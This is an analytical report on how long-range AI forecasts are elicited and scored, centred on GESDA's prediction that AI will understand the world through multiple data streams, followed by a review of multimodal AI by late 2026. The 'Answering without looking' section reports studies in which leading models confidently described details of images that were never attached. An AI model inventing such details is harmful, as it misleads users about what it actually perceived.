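# Expert forecasts of AI over decades: the prediction that machines will combine many data streams, and how such forecasts depend on the next few years

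## What long-range AI forecasts ask, whom they ask, and how an answer is scored

Long-range AI forecasts describe what artificial intelligence will be able to do ten or more years from now. For example, *Multimodal AI*, a brief by the Swiss foundation Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), predicts that in 25 years advanced AI systems will understand the world through multiple data streams, much as humans do. GESDA gives no probability for this prediction and no rule for deciding whether it was right.

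Other forecasts of AI do come with numbers. Some give a year, some a probability, some a whole curve of probabilities over time, and it is tempting to set them side by side as if they answered the same question. Usually they do not. They differ in the event they describe, in the people behind them, and in their horizon, which is the time between making a forecast and the date it speaks of. (METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the similar phrase "time horizon" for something else: the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate.)

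*Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies*, from the US National Academies, groups forecasting methods into four broad families: expert judgement, extrapolation of trends, models, and scenarios. AI forecasting has relied heavily on judgement, probably in part because there was nothing to extrapolate. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) notes that there were no metrics for progress toward a target as broad as human-level machine intelligence. Researchers therefore use expert elicitation, which means any structured way of getting judgements about an uncertain matter from people who know the field.

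### Ways of asking

The crudest method is to ask one expert. Forecasters call the result a "genius forecast", and its quality depends on that one person. Several experts meeting together know more than one, but the National Academies list common problems with such meetings: a forceful member sways the others, irrelevant talk affects the answer, and people agree because disagreeing is uncomfortable. Much of the design of elicitation methods aims to gather the experts' knowledge while avoiding these problems.

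In a one-off survey, each person answers once, alone, and the analyst combines the answers afterwards. Large surveys of AI researchers work this way. They typically collect a few dates or probabilities from each respondent, which the analyst turns into a curve. The analyst must then choose how to merge the curves. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, AI Impacts, a research group that runs such surveys, rates the numerical effect of merging by the median as high, but has very low confidence that this is an improvement.

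The Delphi method lets experts share their views anonymously. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed it around 1950 for the US Air Force. An early long-range example, which RAND reported in 1964, looked fifty years ahead. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes the classical procedure. The organisers often begin by asking panelists which issues matter, and use the replies to write closed questions. Each panelist answers alone and gives reasons. The organisers then send each panelist an anonymous summary of the group's answers and arguments, along with the panelist's own earlier answer, and everyone may revise. This repeats until the answers settle, the panel agrees, or the planned rounds are finished. In forecasting, the result is usually a median date or probability with some measure of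 spread.

Anonymity lets panelists change their minds without losing face, which is an advantage over a meeting. But a panel can still converge on a wrong answer. Khodyakov and colleagues warn that extra rounds drive people away and can force a consensus, with dissenters changing their answers just to be finished. Panels are also small and hand-picked. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran a Delphi on how to forecast AI, they invited 32 experts; 15 took part and 12 completed the second round.

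In a workshop, the experts meet. GESDA gathers researchers online for two to four hours under an academic chair and asks what breakthroughs lie ahead, what obstacles stand in the way, and when those obstacles might be overcome. It does not seek consensus. Staff writers turn the discussion into a brief, which the participants may edit and the chair approves. The brief is a story about possible futures, and GESDA's *About the Science Breakthrough Radar* says its trends are "not absolute predictions". One reasonable defense of this approach is the National Academies' view that a forecast succeeds if it helps people make better decisions, and that accuracy is not strictly required. But a story like this can't be scored as right or wrong, so readers can't use it to learn how far to trust the experts behind it.

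Forecasting tournaments are designed around scoring. Organisers write many questions with definite answers, competitors assign probabilities or full distributions to the possible answers, and everyone is scored once the answers are known. Researchers call people with high measured accuracy in past tournaments superforecasters. It is a large assumption that skill on questions resolved within months carries over to questions that take decades to resolve.

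Finally, in a repeated panel, the organisers question the same people at intervals. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers its eighth wave. If two separate surveys give different dates, either people changed their minds or different people replied. A panel's organisers can distinguish between these explanations by comparing only those who answered both times.

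### Reading a median and two quartiles

People who forecast a date often give three years instead of one. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercial AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all the useful non-physical work of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts' median answers were 2039, 2050 and 2065. A panelist who gave those same years would put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2039 (her lower quartile), 50% by 2050 (her median) and 75% by 2065 (her upper quartile), leaving a 25% chance that it doesn't arrive by 2065. Her median would not mean that she expected AGI to arrive in 2050 itself.

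The Institute asked for these years on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The years are therefore conditional forecasts, based on the probability of one event given that another happens. If the imaginary panelist also says 80%, her overall probability of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It reaches 50% only when her conditional probability reaches 62.5%, somewhere in the later 2050s. Quoting her "2050" without the condition therefore makes her forecast seem several years earlier than it is.

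A group median also does not show whether the panel's members are unsure or disagree with one another. The median could be 2050 because every member is deeply unsure, or because each is certain of a different year.

### Deciding what counts as right

Resolution criteria are rules, fixed in advance, for deciding whether a forecast came true. Good criteria specify the event, the deadline, and the data or judge used to decide the outcome. The claim that AI will "understand" the world has no such criteria, so a reader in the 2050s could call it true or false depending on how they define "understand".

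No instrument can settle whether a target like AGI has been reached, so the Forecasting Research Institute leaves the decision to its panel and counts AGI as existing when more than half of the members agree that it does. This makes the question answerable but also changes it, because respondents are now forecasting what their colleagues will say. The Institute's report obscured this difference when it gave a figure of 23% for a "rapid" AI scenario in 2030. A critic in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected that the figure was not a probability. Experts had estimated what share of the panel would pick that scenario as the closest match to reality, and the Institute corrected its report to say so. An expert who is sure that 23% of her colleagues will pick the rapid scenario may think it has almost no chance of winning a majority.

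### Scoring a probability

When a forecast's date has arrived and its criteria are clear, the Brier score can measure how accurate it was. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who said 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not. Things with a 20% chance do happen, so the event happening doesn't prove her wrong, but she still does worse than someone who said 60%. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

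The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that would not tempt a forecaster to say something other than what she thought. (His version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and doubles the figures above.) A little algebra shows why the temptation disappears. If a forecaster believes the chance is 20% but states some other probability *q*, the score she should expect is

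0.2(1 − *q*)² + 0.8*q*² = (*q* − 0.2)² + 0.16,

which is smallest when *q* is 0.2. Honesty costs her 0.16 on average. Rounding down to zero costs 0.20, and retreating to 50% costs 0.25.

Scoring rules with this property are called proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes another that the forecasting platform uses, in which the score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The rule extends to full distributions, where the score depends on the probability density at the true answer. It also heavily penalizes misplaced certainty. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.009 to the score if the forecaster is right and subtracts 2.3 if she is wrong.

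A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about one in five events given a 20% chance occur. This is different from scoring well on any one question. Brier checked the calibration of 85 rain forecasts. It rained more often when the stated probability was higher, but only half the time when the forecaster put the chance at 80% or above. Forecasts can also be calibrated without being useful. A forecaster who says 30% every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

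Telling good forecasters from worse ones takes many resolved questions, which long-range AI forecasting lacks. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. On a single question, the second forecaster scores better whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. Her expected Brier score is worse by only 0.01, so it would take more than 300 independent questions like this one to distinguish the gap from luck by the usual standard of two standard errors. A person who forecasts AI in 2050 has typically answered only a handful of closely related questions, none of which will resolve for decades.

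### Three meanings of "sensitive dependence"

GESDA warns in its 25-year forecast that what happens that far out will show a "sensitive dependence" on how AI develops in the near term. The phrase comes from physics. According to the American Physical Society (APS), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz was running a computer model of the weather and typed in .506 where the machine had stored .506127, assuming the difference was inconsequential. The rounding error grew until it dominated the result. Lorenz (1963) then showed in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* that slightly different starting states can evolve into considerably different ones.

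In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008), a chaotic system must also be deterministic, meaning that a given state always leads to the same later history, and nonlinear, meaning roughly that effects are not proportional to causes. From almost any starting point, a small initial gap δ between two states grows on average like δe^(λt), where *t* is time and λ is a positive constant. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely therefore extends the reliable forecast by only a fixed amount of time.

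Nobody has equations of this kind for AI, so the phrase is a metaphor when GESDA applies it to AI. It could mean any of three things, with quite different implications.

Errors in a growth rate compound. Suppose some measure of AI doubles every year, and a forecaster believes it doubles every fifteen months. After two years her forecast is about a quarter too low. After ten years it is too low by a factor of 4, and after twenty-five by a factor of 32. Her dates are less wrong, since she expects a thousandfold increase to take about twelve and a half years and it takes ten. This growth is not chaotic, because a 1% error in the starting level remains a 1% error, and anyone who knows the right rate can predict the whole course. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this sort of multiplication by a constant as an example of growth that a loose definition of chaos would wrongly include.

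The next few years may also reveal which hypothesis is right. Suppose a forecaster is evenly split between two views of AI progress. One gives an 80% chance of some milestone by 2050 and the other gives 20%, so she forecasts 50%. Three years later, a result comes in that was four times as likely on the optimistic view. She now gives that view 80%, and her forecast rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. A result four times as likely on the pessimistic view would have lowered it to 32%. Her forecast is highly sensitive to the near term even though the result may have had no influence on what happens in 2050, unlike an early change in a chaotic system, which alters the later trajectory.

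Or events in the next few years may change what follows. A war might cut off the supply of chips, or governments might agree to limit the largest training runs, and either would change AI in 2050. This is the closest of the three to the physicist's idea of chaos, but the events need not be small and the process need not be deterministic. A better comparison is a cone balanced on its tip, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the mathematician Henri Poincaré. The slightest push decides which way the cone falls, but the cone is not chaotic, partly because it has only one unstable point and chaos usually requires instability nearly everywhere. If AI resembles the cone, the next few years matter more than the years after them, which would not be true if AI were chaotic, because later years would be just as sensitive to small events.

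A government can wait and watch if it expects only to learn from the next few years, but not if it expects them to settle the outcome. Conditional forecasts help somewhat to distinguish these cases, since an organiser can ask for the probability of a milestone by 2050 both with and without some event in 2028. But a large gap between the two answers does not show that the event would cause the milestone, because respondents may simply regard the event as a sign of where AI was already heading.

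## GESDA's 25-year forecast that AI will understand the world through multiple data streams

GESDA publishes its forecasts in the Science Breakthrough Radar, a set of short briefs on what researchers expect from their own fields, written for readers including scientists, diplomats, businesses and ordinary citizens. Each brief divides a topic into four sub-fields and gives each sub-field one entry each for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The 2023 edition had 27 briefs and therefore 324 entries (27 × 4 × 3), the same as the number of "breakthroughs" that GESDA (2023) advertised. So every sub-field gets a 25-year entry, even if no one has a firm view that far ahead.

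"Multimodal AI" was one of the four sub-fields under "Advanced AI". A modality is a kind of data, such as text, images, sound or radar returns. Multimodal AI takes in or produces more than one modality and relates them to each other.

### The three horizons

GESDA expects that in five years, AI that handles text and images will automate a wide range of knowledge work tasks, leaving the industry "entirely disrupted". It also expects generative AI to make long videos that nobody can tell from human work. It predicts that other kinds of data will be too scarce for AI to expand into new modalities, so developers will turn to synthetic data, which AI models produce.

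At ten years, better algorithms and a concerted effort to collect data have added more modalities. Precision medicine benefits, and AI systems grasp physical concepts and social dynamics well enough to work safely beside people in shops, care and schools. GESDA adds that the extra modalities might give rise to in-context learning and episodic memory, opening a path to AGI, which it does not define. (In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. Text-only models could already do it in 2020, so it is an odd thing to expect from extra modalities in the 2030s.)

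GESDA forecasts that in 25 years, the more general AI systems will use multiple data streams to understand their surroundings, much as humans do. Specialist systems will use whatever types of data suit their task, including types that humans can't sense. GESDA also expects science to speed up because AI will be able to analyse very different kinds of data together.

The warning about "sensitive dependence" opens this last entry, and the next sentence begins "However, we can predict". GESDA therefore expects AI to understand the world through multiple data streams in 25 years regardless of how the next few years go, though much else about AI may depend on them.

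GESDA gives some reasons for that confidence. Humans and animals use several senses to get around. Correlations between data sources can speed up learning and tie a language model's knowledge to physical reality, and people could communicate with machines in more ways. Working examples already existed, including self-driving cars that combine cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). These are good reasons to think developers will want multimodal systems however the next few years turn out, but much weaker reasons to expect understanding like a human's, since a car can combine radar with video without understanding a road as a human driver does.

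GESDA does not say which near-term outcomes matter most or how they would change the later ones. The main obstacle it discusses is the shortage of training data beyond text and images. Robotics groups were pooling their data into large open collections, which GESDA saw as a possible solution.

### Dating the page

GESDA's page is undated, so it is unclear when the 25 years end. In the brief that contains the page, GESDA writes that "last year" AI predicted the structure of nearly every known protein and brought capable chatbots to the general public. Both happened in 2022, which dates the text to 2023. This is consistent with GESDA's announcement of an updated brief on Advanced AI for its 2023 edition.

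The score box on the page is newer. It refers to uncertainty, transformative effect and scope for action, the scheme GESDA (2024) describes, and GESDA's *Top Trends 2024* (2024) says the foundation renewed its method that year. GESDA's *Quantum Revolution & Advanced AI* also lists Advanced AI beside Robotics and Embodied Intelligence, a topic that first appeared in 2024. GESDA most likely wrote the forecast for the 2023 edition and kept it in the 2024 edition with a new score. If so, its horizons fall in 2028, 2033 and 2048.

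### From workshop to brief

GESDA's staff now choose the sub-fields with the academic chair, and participants receive the questions before the two-to-four-hour online workshop. GESDA asks when researchers might overcome the obstacles and what the consequences would be for the field at 5, 10 and 25 years. According to GESDA, a lead discussant gives a short talk on each sub-field, and the chair then opens the discussion to everyone.

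The workshop runs in the spirit of the Chatham House Rule. GESDA publishes the participants' names but doesn't attribute remarks to them. Participants never have to state a probability, in the meeting or when they edit the brief that staff writers draft from it.

This anonymity differs from a Delphi panel's because it protects a researcher only from outsiders who might quote her. Her colleagues still hear everything she says, and they have all just listened to the lead discussant. The problems the National Academies list for expert meetings, such as forceful members and reluctance to disagree, could all arise here.

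GESDA says it carries divergent views forward without reconciling them, and to some extent it does. In the 2023 brief, it reports predictions that AI will need improved approaches, along with the opposing view that continued scaling could handle the outstanding problems well enough for many applications. But that disagreement appears in the background text, while the entries at each horizon present a single view. A reader therefore can't tell whether everyone in the workshop expected AI to understand the world through multiple streams or one person suggested it and nobody objected.

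The 2023 forecast may also have involved fewer people than this procedure suggests. GESDA (2022) reports that 104 scientists in 25 workshops supplied the first edition's briefs, and that one to three "scientific moderators" per topic then revised them for the second. GESDA also calls the 2023 text on Advanced AI an update. If that text was updated the same way, a very small group could have written the sentence about 2048.

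### The Anticipation Potential score

The only number GESDA attaches to a topic's forecasts is its "Anticipation Potential", which comes from a survey of a larger group of researchers. In the current version, GESDA gives respondents some context from the workshop and asks how significant the possible advances are and how much room there is to shape them now. Each of these two dimensions has two indicators, and most indicators have three or four "proxies", the specific things the survey measures. The survey does not ask how likely any breakthrough is, so the number is not a probability.

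GESDA uses equal weights at every level of averaging. It averages proxies into indicators, indicators into dimensions, and the two dimensions into a score for each sub-field. It then averages the four sub-field scores into the topic's score. Published scores lie between 0 and 1. GESDA's *Futures Research* records 0.519 for the topic in 2024 and 0.607 in 2025, under an earlier version of the formula.

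This example calculation for one imaginary sub-field uses invented answers and an invented scale that spaces the waiting times evenly (0 for "now", 0.25 for 5 years, 0.5 for 10, 0.75 for 25 and 1 for longer).

| Dimension | Indicator | Answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significance | Impact on research | Use in other fields 0.8; the field's own foundations 0.6; new research territory 0.7; unified explanations 0.5 | 0.65 |
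| Significance | Impact on the world | People 0.6; societies 0.9; planet 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Room for action | Expected wait | 10 years | 0.50 |
| Room for action | Openness of the research | Directions 0.8; theories 0.6; methods 0.7 | 0.70 |

Significance is (0.65 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.625 and room for action is (0.50 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.60, so the score is about 0.61. If the respondents expected to wait 25 years instead of 10 and their other answers stayed the same, the score would rise to about 0.68.

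GESDA designed the score to rise with the expected wait for a breakthrough because, it explains, it wants to measure scope for action, which grows as the horizon lengthens, rather than urgency. This is defensible for a foundation that works with diplomats, since governments can more easily agree on rules for a technology before companies have built businesses on it. But it is strange that a topic's score falls as its breakthroughs approach and rises if researchers become more pessimistic about when they will arrive. It is also strange that the expected wait alone makes up a quarter of the score, while impact on societies makes up a twelfth.

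Readers could easily misinterpret the Radar's main graphic, which is a star. GESDA's *How to read the Radar* explains that a longer point means researchers think it is more important to anticipate developments in that field now. With the current formula, a point may be long partly because researchers expect nothing major for decades.

The formula in GESDA (2022) gave higher scores to breakthroughs that were closer, the opposite of the current formula. It combined four dimensions: expected time to maturity, transformational effect, awareness among stakeholders, and "existential impact" on people, society and the planet. Low awareness also raised the score, because GESDA then thought that both closeness and low awareness implied a greater need for anticipation. The first three dimensions together had a weight of 75%, so timing counted for a quarter, as it does now. The three-part score on the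 multimodal page came between these two versions, and scores from the three versions cannot be meaningfully compared.

GESDA acknowledges that its respondents are not a representative sample. For 2022 it contacted 8,680 experts and 743 replied, most of them experienced researchers in Europe and North America. GESDA gives the response rate as about 6.3%, but those figures imply 8.6%.

### What changed in the 2026 edition

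The Radar's fifth edition is dated 2026 but evidently came out in late 2025. GESDA's *2026 Executive Summary and Highlights* (2026) refers to the highlights of the 2025 Radar. GESDA's *Artificial Intelligence* replaced the brief on Advanced AI and has four new sub-fields: the future of generative AI, world-modelling and embodied AI, AI for science, and AI foundations. A world model lets an AI system predict how its environment will respond to its actions. Embodied AI learns by perceiving and acting in a real or simulated environment, as a robot does.

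Multimodal AI no longer has a heading, but it appears under several of the new ones.

| Horizon | Multimodal AI (2023 text) | Artificial Intelligence (2026 edition) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Text and images automate much knowledge work; data shortages hold back other modalities | Researchers combine vision, sound and language with rudimentary world models in simulations |
| 10 years | AI works with more modalities and grasps physical concepts and social dynamics | Generative AI uses multimodal information more effectively; agents have deeper world models |
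| 25 years | General systems understand the world through multiple data streams | Multimodal perception "becomes standard" as embodied AI achieves human-like capabilities |

Both editions put mature multimodal perception 25 years away and associate it with human abilities. Counted from late 2025, that means 2050, about two years later than in the earlier edition. I would not read much into this delay on its own, because GESDA only places entries at 5, 10 or 25 years and so could not have recorded that something was now 23 years away.

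The earlier entries changed more. GESDA now predicts that AI will combine sound with vision and language within five years, although only at a basic level and in simulations. It has dropped the collapse of the knowledge industry and the path from extra modalities to AGI. In the five-year entry on generative AI, GESDA writes that models "continue to improve". The 25-year entry on embodied AI now includes "advanced self-awareness", which would be at least as hard to verify as understanding.

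The new entries also omit the warning about sensitive dependence. Instead, GESDA writes in the executive summary that it is "extraordinarily difficult" to know what comes next in AI, and that current trends are unlikely to continue smoothly. GESDA's doubts in 2023 were about the distant future, but they now start with the immediate future.

New participants are a likelier explanation for this than new evidence. Two more years of AI progress could explain some of it, but fast progress would normally make forecasters bolder about the next five years, and these entries became more cautious. GESDA (2026) welcomes 13 new committees and names Advanced AI among their subjects. (It calls these "entirely new topics", although Advanced AI was on the Radar by 2022.) In the resulting brief, GESDA takes a side in a live dispute. It writes that transformers, the architecture behind today's language models,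 are inadequate for continuous signals from the real world, and that world models and embodiment are vital for "true intelligence". A committee that believes this would expect less from scaling up current models and more from robots.

The new headings also matter because nobody had to write a 25-year entry on "Multimodal AI" once it was no longer a sub-field. Participants had to fit any views on the subject under robots or generative models.

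GESDA doesn't publish enough to distinguish between these explanations. It names its participants, so an outsider could check how many people served on both committees, but the rule against attribution would still hide whether any of them had changed their minds. A repeated panel such as LEAP can show this. The two editions therefore give only weak evidence about how much near-term progress changes a long-range forecast, even though the prediction that GESDA had exempted from its warning was still there after two of the "next few years" had passed.

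### Possible futures and predictions

Nobody can show that a forecast is wrong if it has no probability and no resolution criteria. GESDA answers that it isn't trying to pick the most likely future. GESDA's *The Value of Science Anticipation* presents the future as a range of possibilities that people can still influence, and GESDA says its workshops exist to set out that range.

This argument has some merit. A diplomat drafting rules for robots in care homes may need to know about a development with a one-in-ten chance of happening, and a brief that covered only the most likely future would omit it. That is a reason to include unlikely developments, but an expert can also state how likely each one is, which the diplomat would probably want to know.

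The multimodal page also doesn't fit the description. It gives one future per horizon and introduces the last with "we can predict". A range would need at least one alternative, such as a future in which developers never find enough data beyond text and images. GESDA expects a shortage of such data to hold back progress at five years, but expects a concerted effort to collect data to have eased it by ten years.

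The page also goes beyond the limits that GESDA sets itself. According to GESDA, the Radar covers only scientific and technological breakthroughs, and how these might develop "given their current trajectories". The disruption of the knowledge industry is an economic outcome. And if AI in 2048 depends sensitively on the next few years, AI's current trajectory is a poor guide to what it will be like then.

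One could still judge a map of possible futures by whether it left out the future that arrived, but this test is useful only if the map rules some futures out. The 2023 forecast rules out very little. GESDA predicted that general AI systems will use more than one data stream, which can be checked. But it reported on the same page that chatbots could already perform complex image analysis, so this prediction would fail only if AI systems lost abilities they already had. GESDA also made the more ambitious prediction that AI will understand the world much as humans do, but the page includes no way to test it.

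GESDA acknowledges some of these dangers in the same essay, warning that information about events that may never happen can make the future seem less open than it is, and that people are tempted to treat projections as facts. Its present-tense entries make this temptation worse, because a forecast for 2048 such as "AI understands the world through multiple data streams" is worded as if it had already come true.

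GESDA has also collected material for more testable forecasts. Its 2022 survey asked respondents when they expected significant advances in each research area, and the foundation used their answers to calculate part of the Anticipation Potential score. It described a few of these expectations in words, reporting in early results, for instance, that researchers expected no major breakthroughs in quantum biology for two decades. If GESDA clearly defined the advance expected in every sub-field and published the median and spread of the predicted years, readers could eventually compare the forecasts with what happened, and the workshops would not have to change.

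### The High-Level Review

In July 2025, GESDA began a review of the Radar by a committee it describes as independent. Stephen Toope, head of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, chaired the ten-member committee, which held a workshop at GESDA's 2025 summit and a full meeting in February 2026. GESDA's *High-level Review* lists five subjects: content, methodology, flexibility, structure and format, and engagement with researchers. On methodology, the committee asked how effective GESDA's approach is "as a mechanism for identifying future science and research breakthroughs".

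The review came at a good time to answer that question with evidence. The first Radar appeared in 2021, so its five-year forecasts were coming due in 2026, and the committee could have compared them with events even without probabilities. None of the five published questions mentions such a comparison. GESDA reports that the review led to a series of recommendations, but does not list them. The score has changed from three parts to two dimensions since the 2026 edition, and GESDA does not say whether the committee influenced the change.

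## How AI combined data streams by late 2026, compared with the forecast

Engineers combined data streams decades before neural networks could. Their method, sensor fusion, merges readings from several sensors so that the result is less uncertain than any single reading.

Suppose a car measures the distance to the vehicle ahead in two ways. One instrument reads 20 m with a typical error (standard deviation) of 1 m. The other reads 23 m with a typical error of 2 m, and the two errors are independent. The most accurate weighted average weights each reading by one over its variance, which is the square of its typical error:

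distance = (20/1² + 23/2²) / (1/1² + 1/2²) = 25.75 / 1.25 = 20.6 m

error = 1 / √(1/1² + 1/2²) = √0.8 ≈ 0.89 m

The worse instrument still reduces the error from 1 m to 0.89 m. A plain average of the two readings would have an error of 1.12 m, so the driver would do better to ignore the second instrument than to trust both equally. A Kalman filter repeats this kind of calculation for a moving object, merging each new reading with a prediction from the last estimate.

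The formula assumes that the two instruments' errors are independent. If fog disturbs both instruments and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the same weights give a true error of 1.06 m, which is worse than using the first instrument alone, but the formula would still give 0.89 m.

The method also assumes that both instruments measure the same quantity, with errors of known size. Neither assumption holds for a photograph of a dog and a recording of a bark, so a multimodal AI system has to learn from examples how the two are related.

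### How neural networks combine modalities

A neural network first turns each type of data into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes how a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba does this. The model splits text into fragments from a vocabulary of 250,000. For sound, it measures the strength of 128 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds and compresses every 16 measurements into one vector. A separate network converts images and video frames. The model then places all the vectors in a single sequence and writes the time in seconds before each piece of video, which helps it match sounds to frames. The sequence can hold ten hours of sound but only 400 seconds of high-definition video at one frame per second, so such video fills it about 90 times as fast.

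The vectors influence one another through attention. From each vector the network computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*, using matrices that it learned in training. The weight that vector *i* gives to vector *j* is

w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d),

where *d* is the length of the keys and the sum runs over every vector that *i* can attend to. The new content of vector *i* is the average of the values under these weights. Suppose the word "barking" scores 2 against a frame with a dog in it and 0 against a frame with a fence, and there is nothing else to attend to. The dog then gets a weight of e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88.

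Like the car's estimate, this is a weighted average whose weights add up to one. But the weights come from training instead of from known errors, and the formula does not guarantee an image any particular weight. In *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence*, Liang (2026) uses the term "modality collapse" for a model that relies on one dominant modality and ignores the others.

Designers also choose when to combine the streams. In early fusion, one network processes text and almost raw image patches together from the first layer. In late fusion, a separate encoder processes the image first, as in Qwen3.5-Omni. For *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models to compare the two designs and found no inherent advantage for late fusion. Prediction error fell at nearly the same rate in both, by about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute,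 and early fusion did slightly better in small models. The models had at most 4 billion active parameters and handled only text and images, so the result may not extend to radar or gene sequences.

Fields define these terms differently. *Towards deployment-centric multimodal AI beyond vision and language* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reserves "late fusion" for systems that process each modality separately and combine only the outputs, as when two classifiers vote. By that definition, Qwen3.5-Omni's arrangement would be intermediate fusion.

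### What multimodal systems could do by late 2026

General models now handle text, images, sound and video together. In April 2026, Alibaba described Qwen3.5-Omni, which it trained on more than 100 million hours of audio-visual material. The model replies in text or speech and can write a program from instructions a user speaks and shows on video. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (May 2026) describes a model that accepts the same four kinds of input and produces video. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (December 2026) reports that its newest conversational model starts to reply aloud in 0.39 seconds, compared with more than a second for the previous generation.

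Robot models treat movement as another type of data. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) represented each movement as a short string of tokens, so a model trained on web images and text could output an arm's next motion much as it outputs a word. Some robots also have tactile sensors, which Liang says help them grasp objects.

Driving systems are the closest to classical sensor fusion. Liu and colleagues note that vehicles with only cameras struggle to detect objects in poor light or bad weather. Waymo's robotaxis combine cameras with radar and lidar, while Tesla has chosen to rely on cameras.

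In biology, the protein model ESM3 (2025) handles a protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure and function together. TerraMind (2025), from IBM and the European Space Agency, combines optical and radar satellite images with elevation data.

Most research still focuses on vision and language, though. Liu and colleagues counted the pairs of modalities in multimodal AI preprints from 2024. About 51% of the pairs joined vision with language, 38% joined one of these with another modality, and 11% involved neither.

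### Answering without looking

Models can often answer the questions in multimodal tests from the wording alone, so a high score doesn't necessarily show that a model combines data streams. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models from 2025 on questions from six well-known tests, with and without the images or video. Without them, the models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy.

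The team also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from a large chest X-ray test, with the images removed. On held-out questions from the same test, this model beat the leading multimodal models, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, because it had learned how the test was written rather than how to read X-rays.

The 70–80% figure overstates the problem somewhat, because it includes lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 76% with the pictures and 48% without them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. But the questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%, which is already a third of GPT-5.1's score with the pictures.

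Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without seeing the images, but luck also affects this remedy. With three models, it removed 77% of a microscopy test with five options per question. Independent guessing by three models would have removed 49% (1 − 0.8³). GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4% on the remaining questions. This is below the 20% expected from guessing, which suggests that the filter tends to keep questions whose wording points to a wrong answer.

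Later results also vary with the test. *Watch Before You Answer* (April 2026) reports that GPT-5-mini answered about 31% of some 263,000 video questions correctly without the video. The paper used these blind runs to pick out questions that need the video. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), for 2,190 of 4,751 questions (46%), at least one of five models answered correctly without the image, though with five attempts per question, many of these could be lucky guesses.

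Other tests do require the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) found that open models scored 34 to 61 percentage points lower when the image was removed. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which includes questions such as whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director, reports a score of 53.6% with the image and 6.6% without it. Models can clearly use images, and much of the weakness lies in the older tests.

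But one of Asadi and colleagues' experiments revealed a fault in the models themselves. They wrote 200 questions about images but attached no images. On average, the leading models of late 2025 confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. A classical system handles a missing input easily, because it treats a dead sensor as one with infinite variance and gives it a weight of zero. If the car's second instrument fails, the reported error rises from 0.89 m back to 1 m.

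Sound is even easier to neglect than pictures. In *OmniReasoning*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a model without sound could answer 45–69% of the questions in four earlier audio-visual tests. They built a new test of 1,150 questions that require both streams. In one question, the model must work out a mother's birth year from an age spoken aloud and a date on a calendar, then compare it with the year engraved inside a ring. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 57.6% overall.

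On the questions about events within a video, three models scored 42–50% with both streams, 11–15% with pictures alone and 16–20% with sound alone. Part of this gap arises because Lin and colleagues removed questions that a model had solved from one stream. Still, the models must have combined the streams to do so much better with both. Adding a second stream sometimes led to errors, too. The larger version of Qwen3.5-Omni answered 212 questions correctly only when it had both streams, but with both it got 77 questions wrong that it had answered correctly from one.

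### The shortage of paired data

To learn how two modalities are related, a model needs paired data, or records of the same thing in both forms. The internet has enormous numbers of captioned photographs and videos with soundtracks, but few other pairs are so easy to find. The largest public question-answering collection for chest X-rays, which Asadi and colleagues used for their text-only model, draws on 160,000 X-ray studies from four American health systems.

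Medical records show why such collections grow slowly. One patient may have a scan but no genetic test, and another may have both, but from different years. Liu and colleagues add that joining two anonymised datasets can make patients identifiable again, so hospitals have good reason not to share them. Data on smell and taste are scarce because the sensors themselves are limited. Liang calls both senses understudied, although researchers have begun to build large datasets from gas sensors.

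### The claims for 2028: video and synthetic data

Without resolution criteria, any verdict on GESDA's claims involves some judgement.

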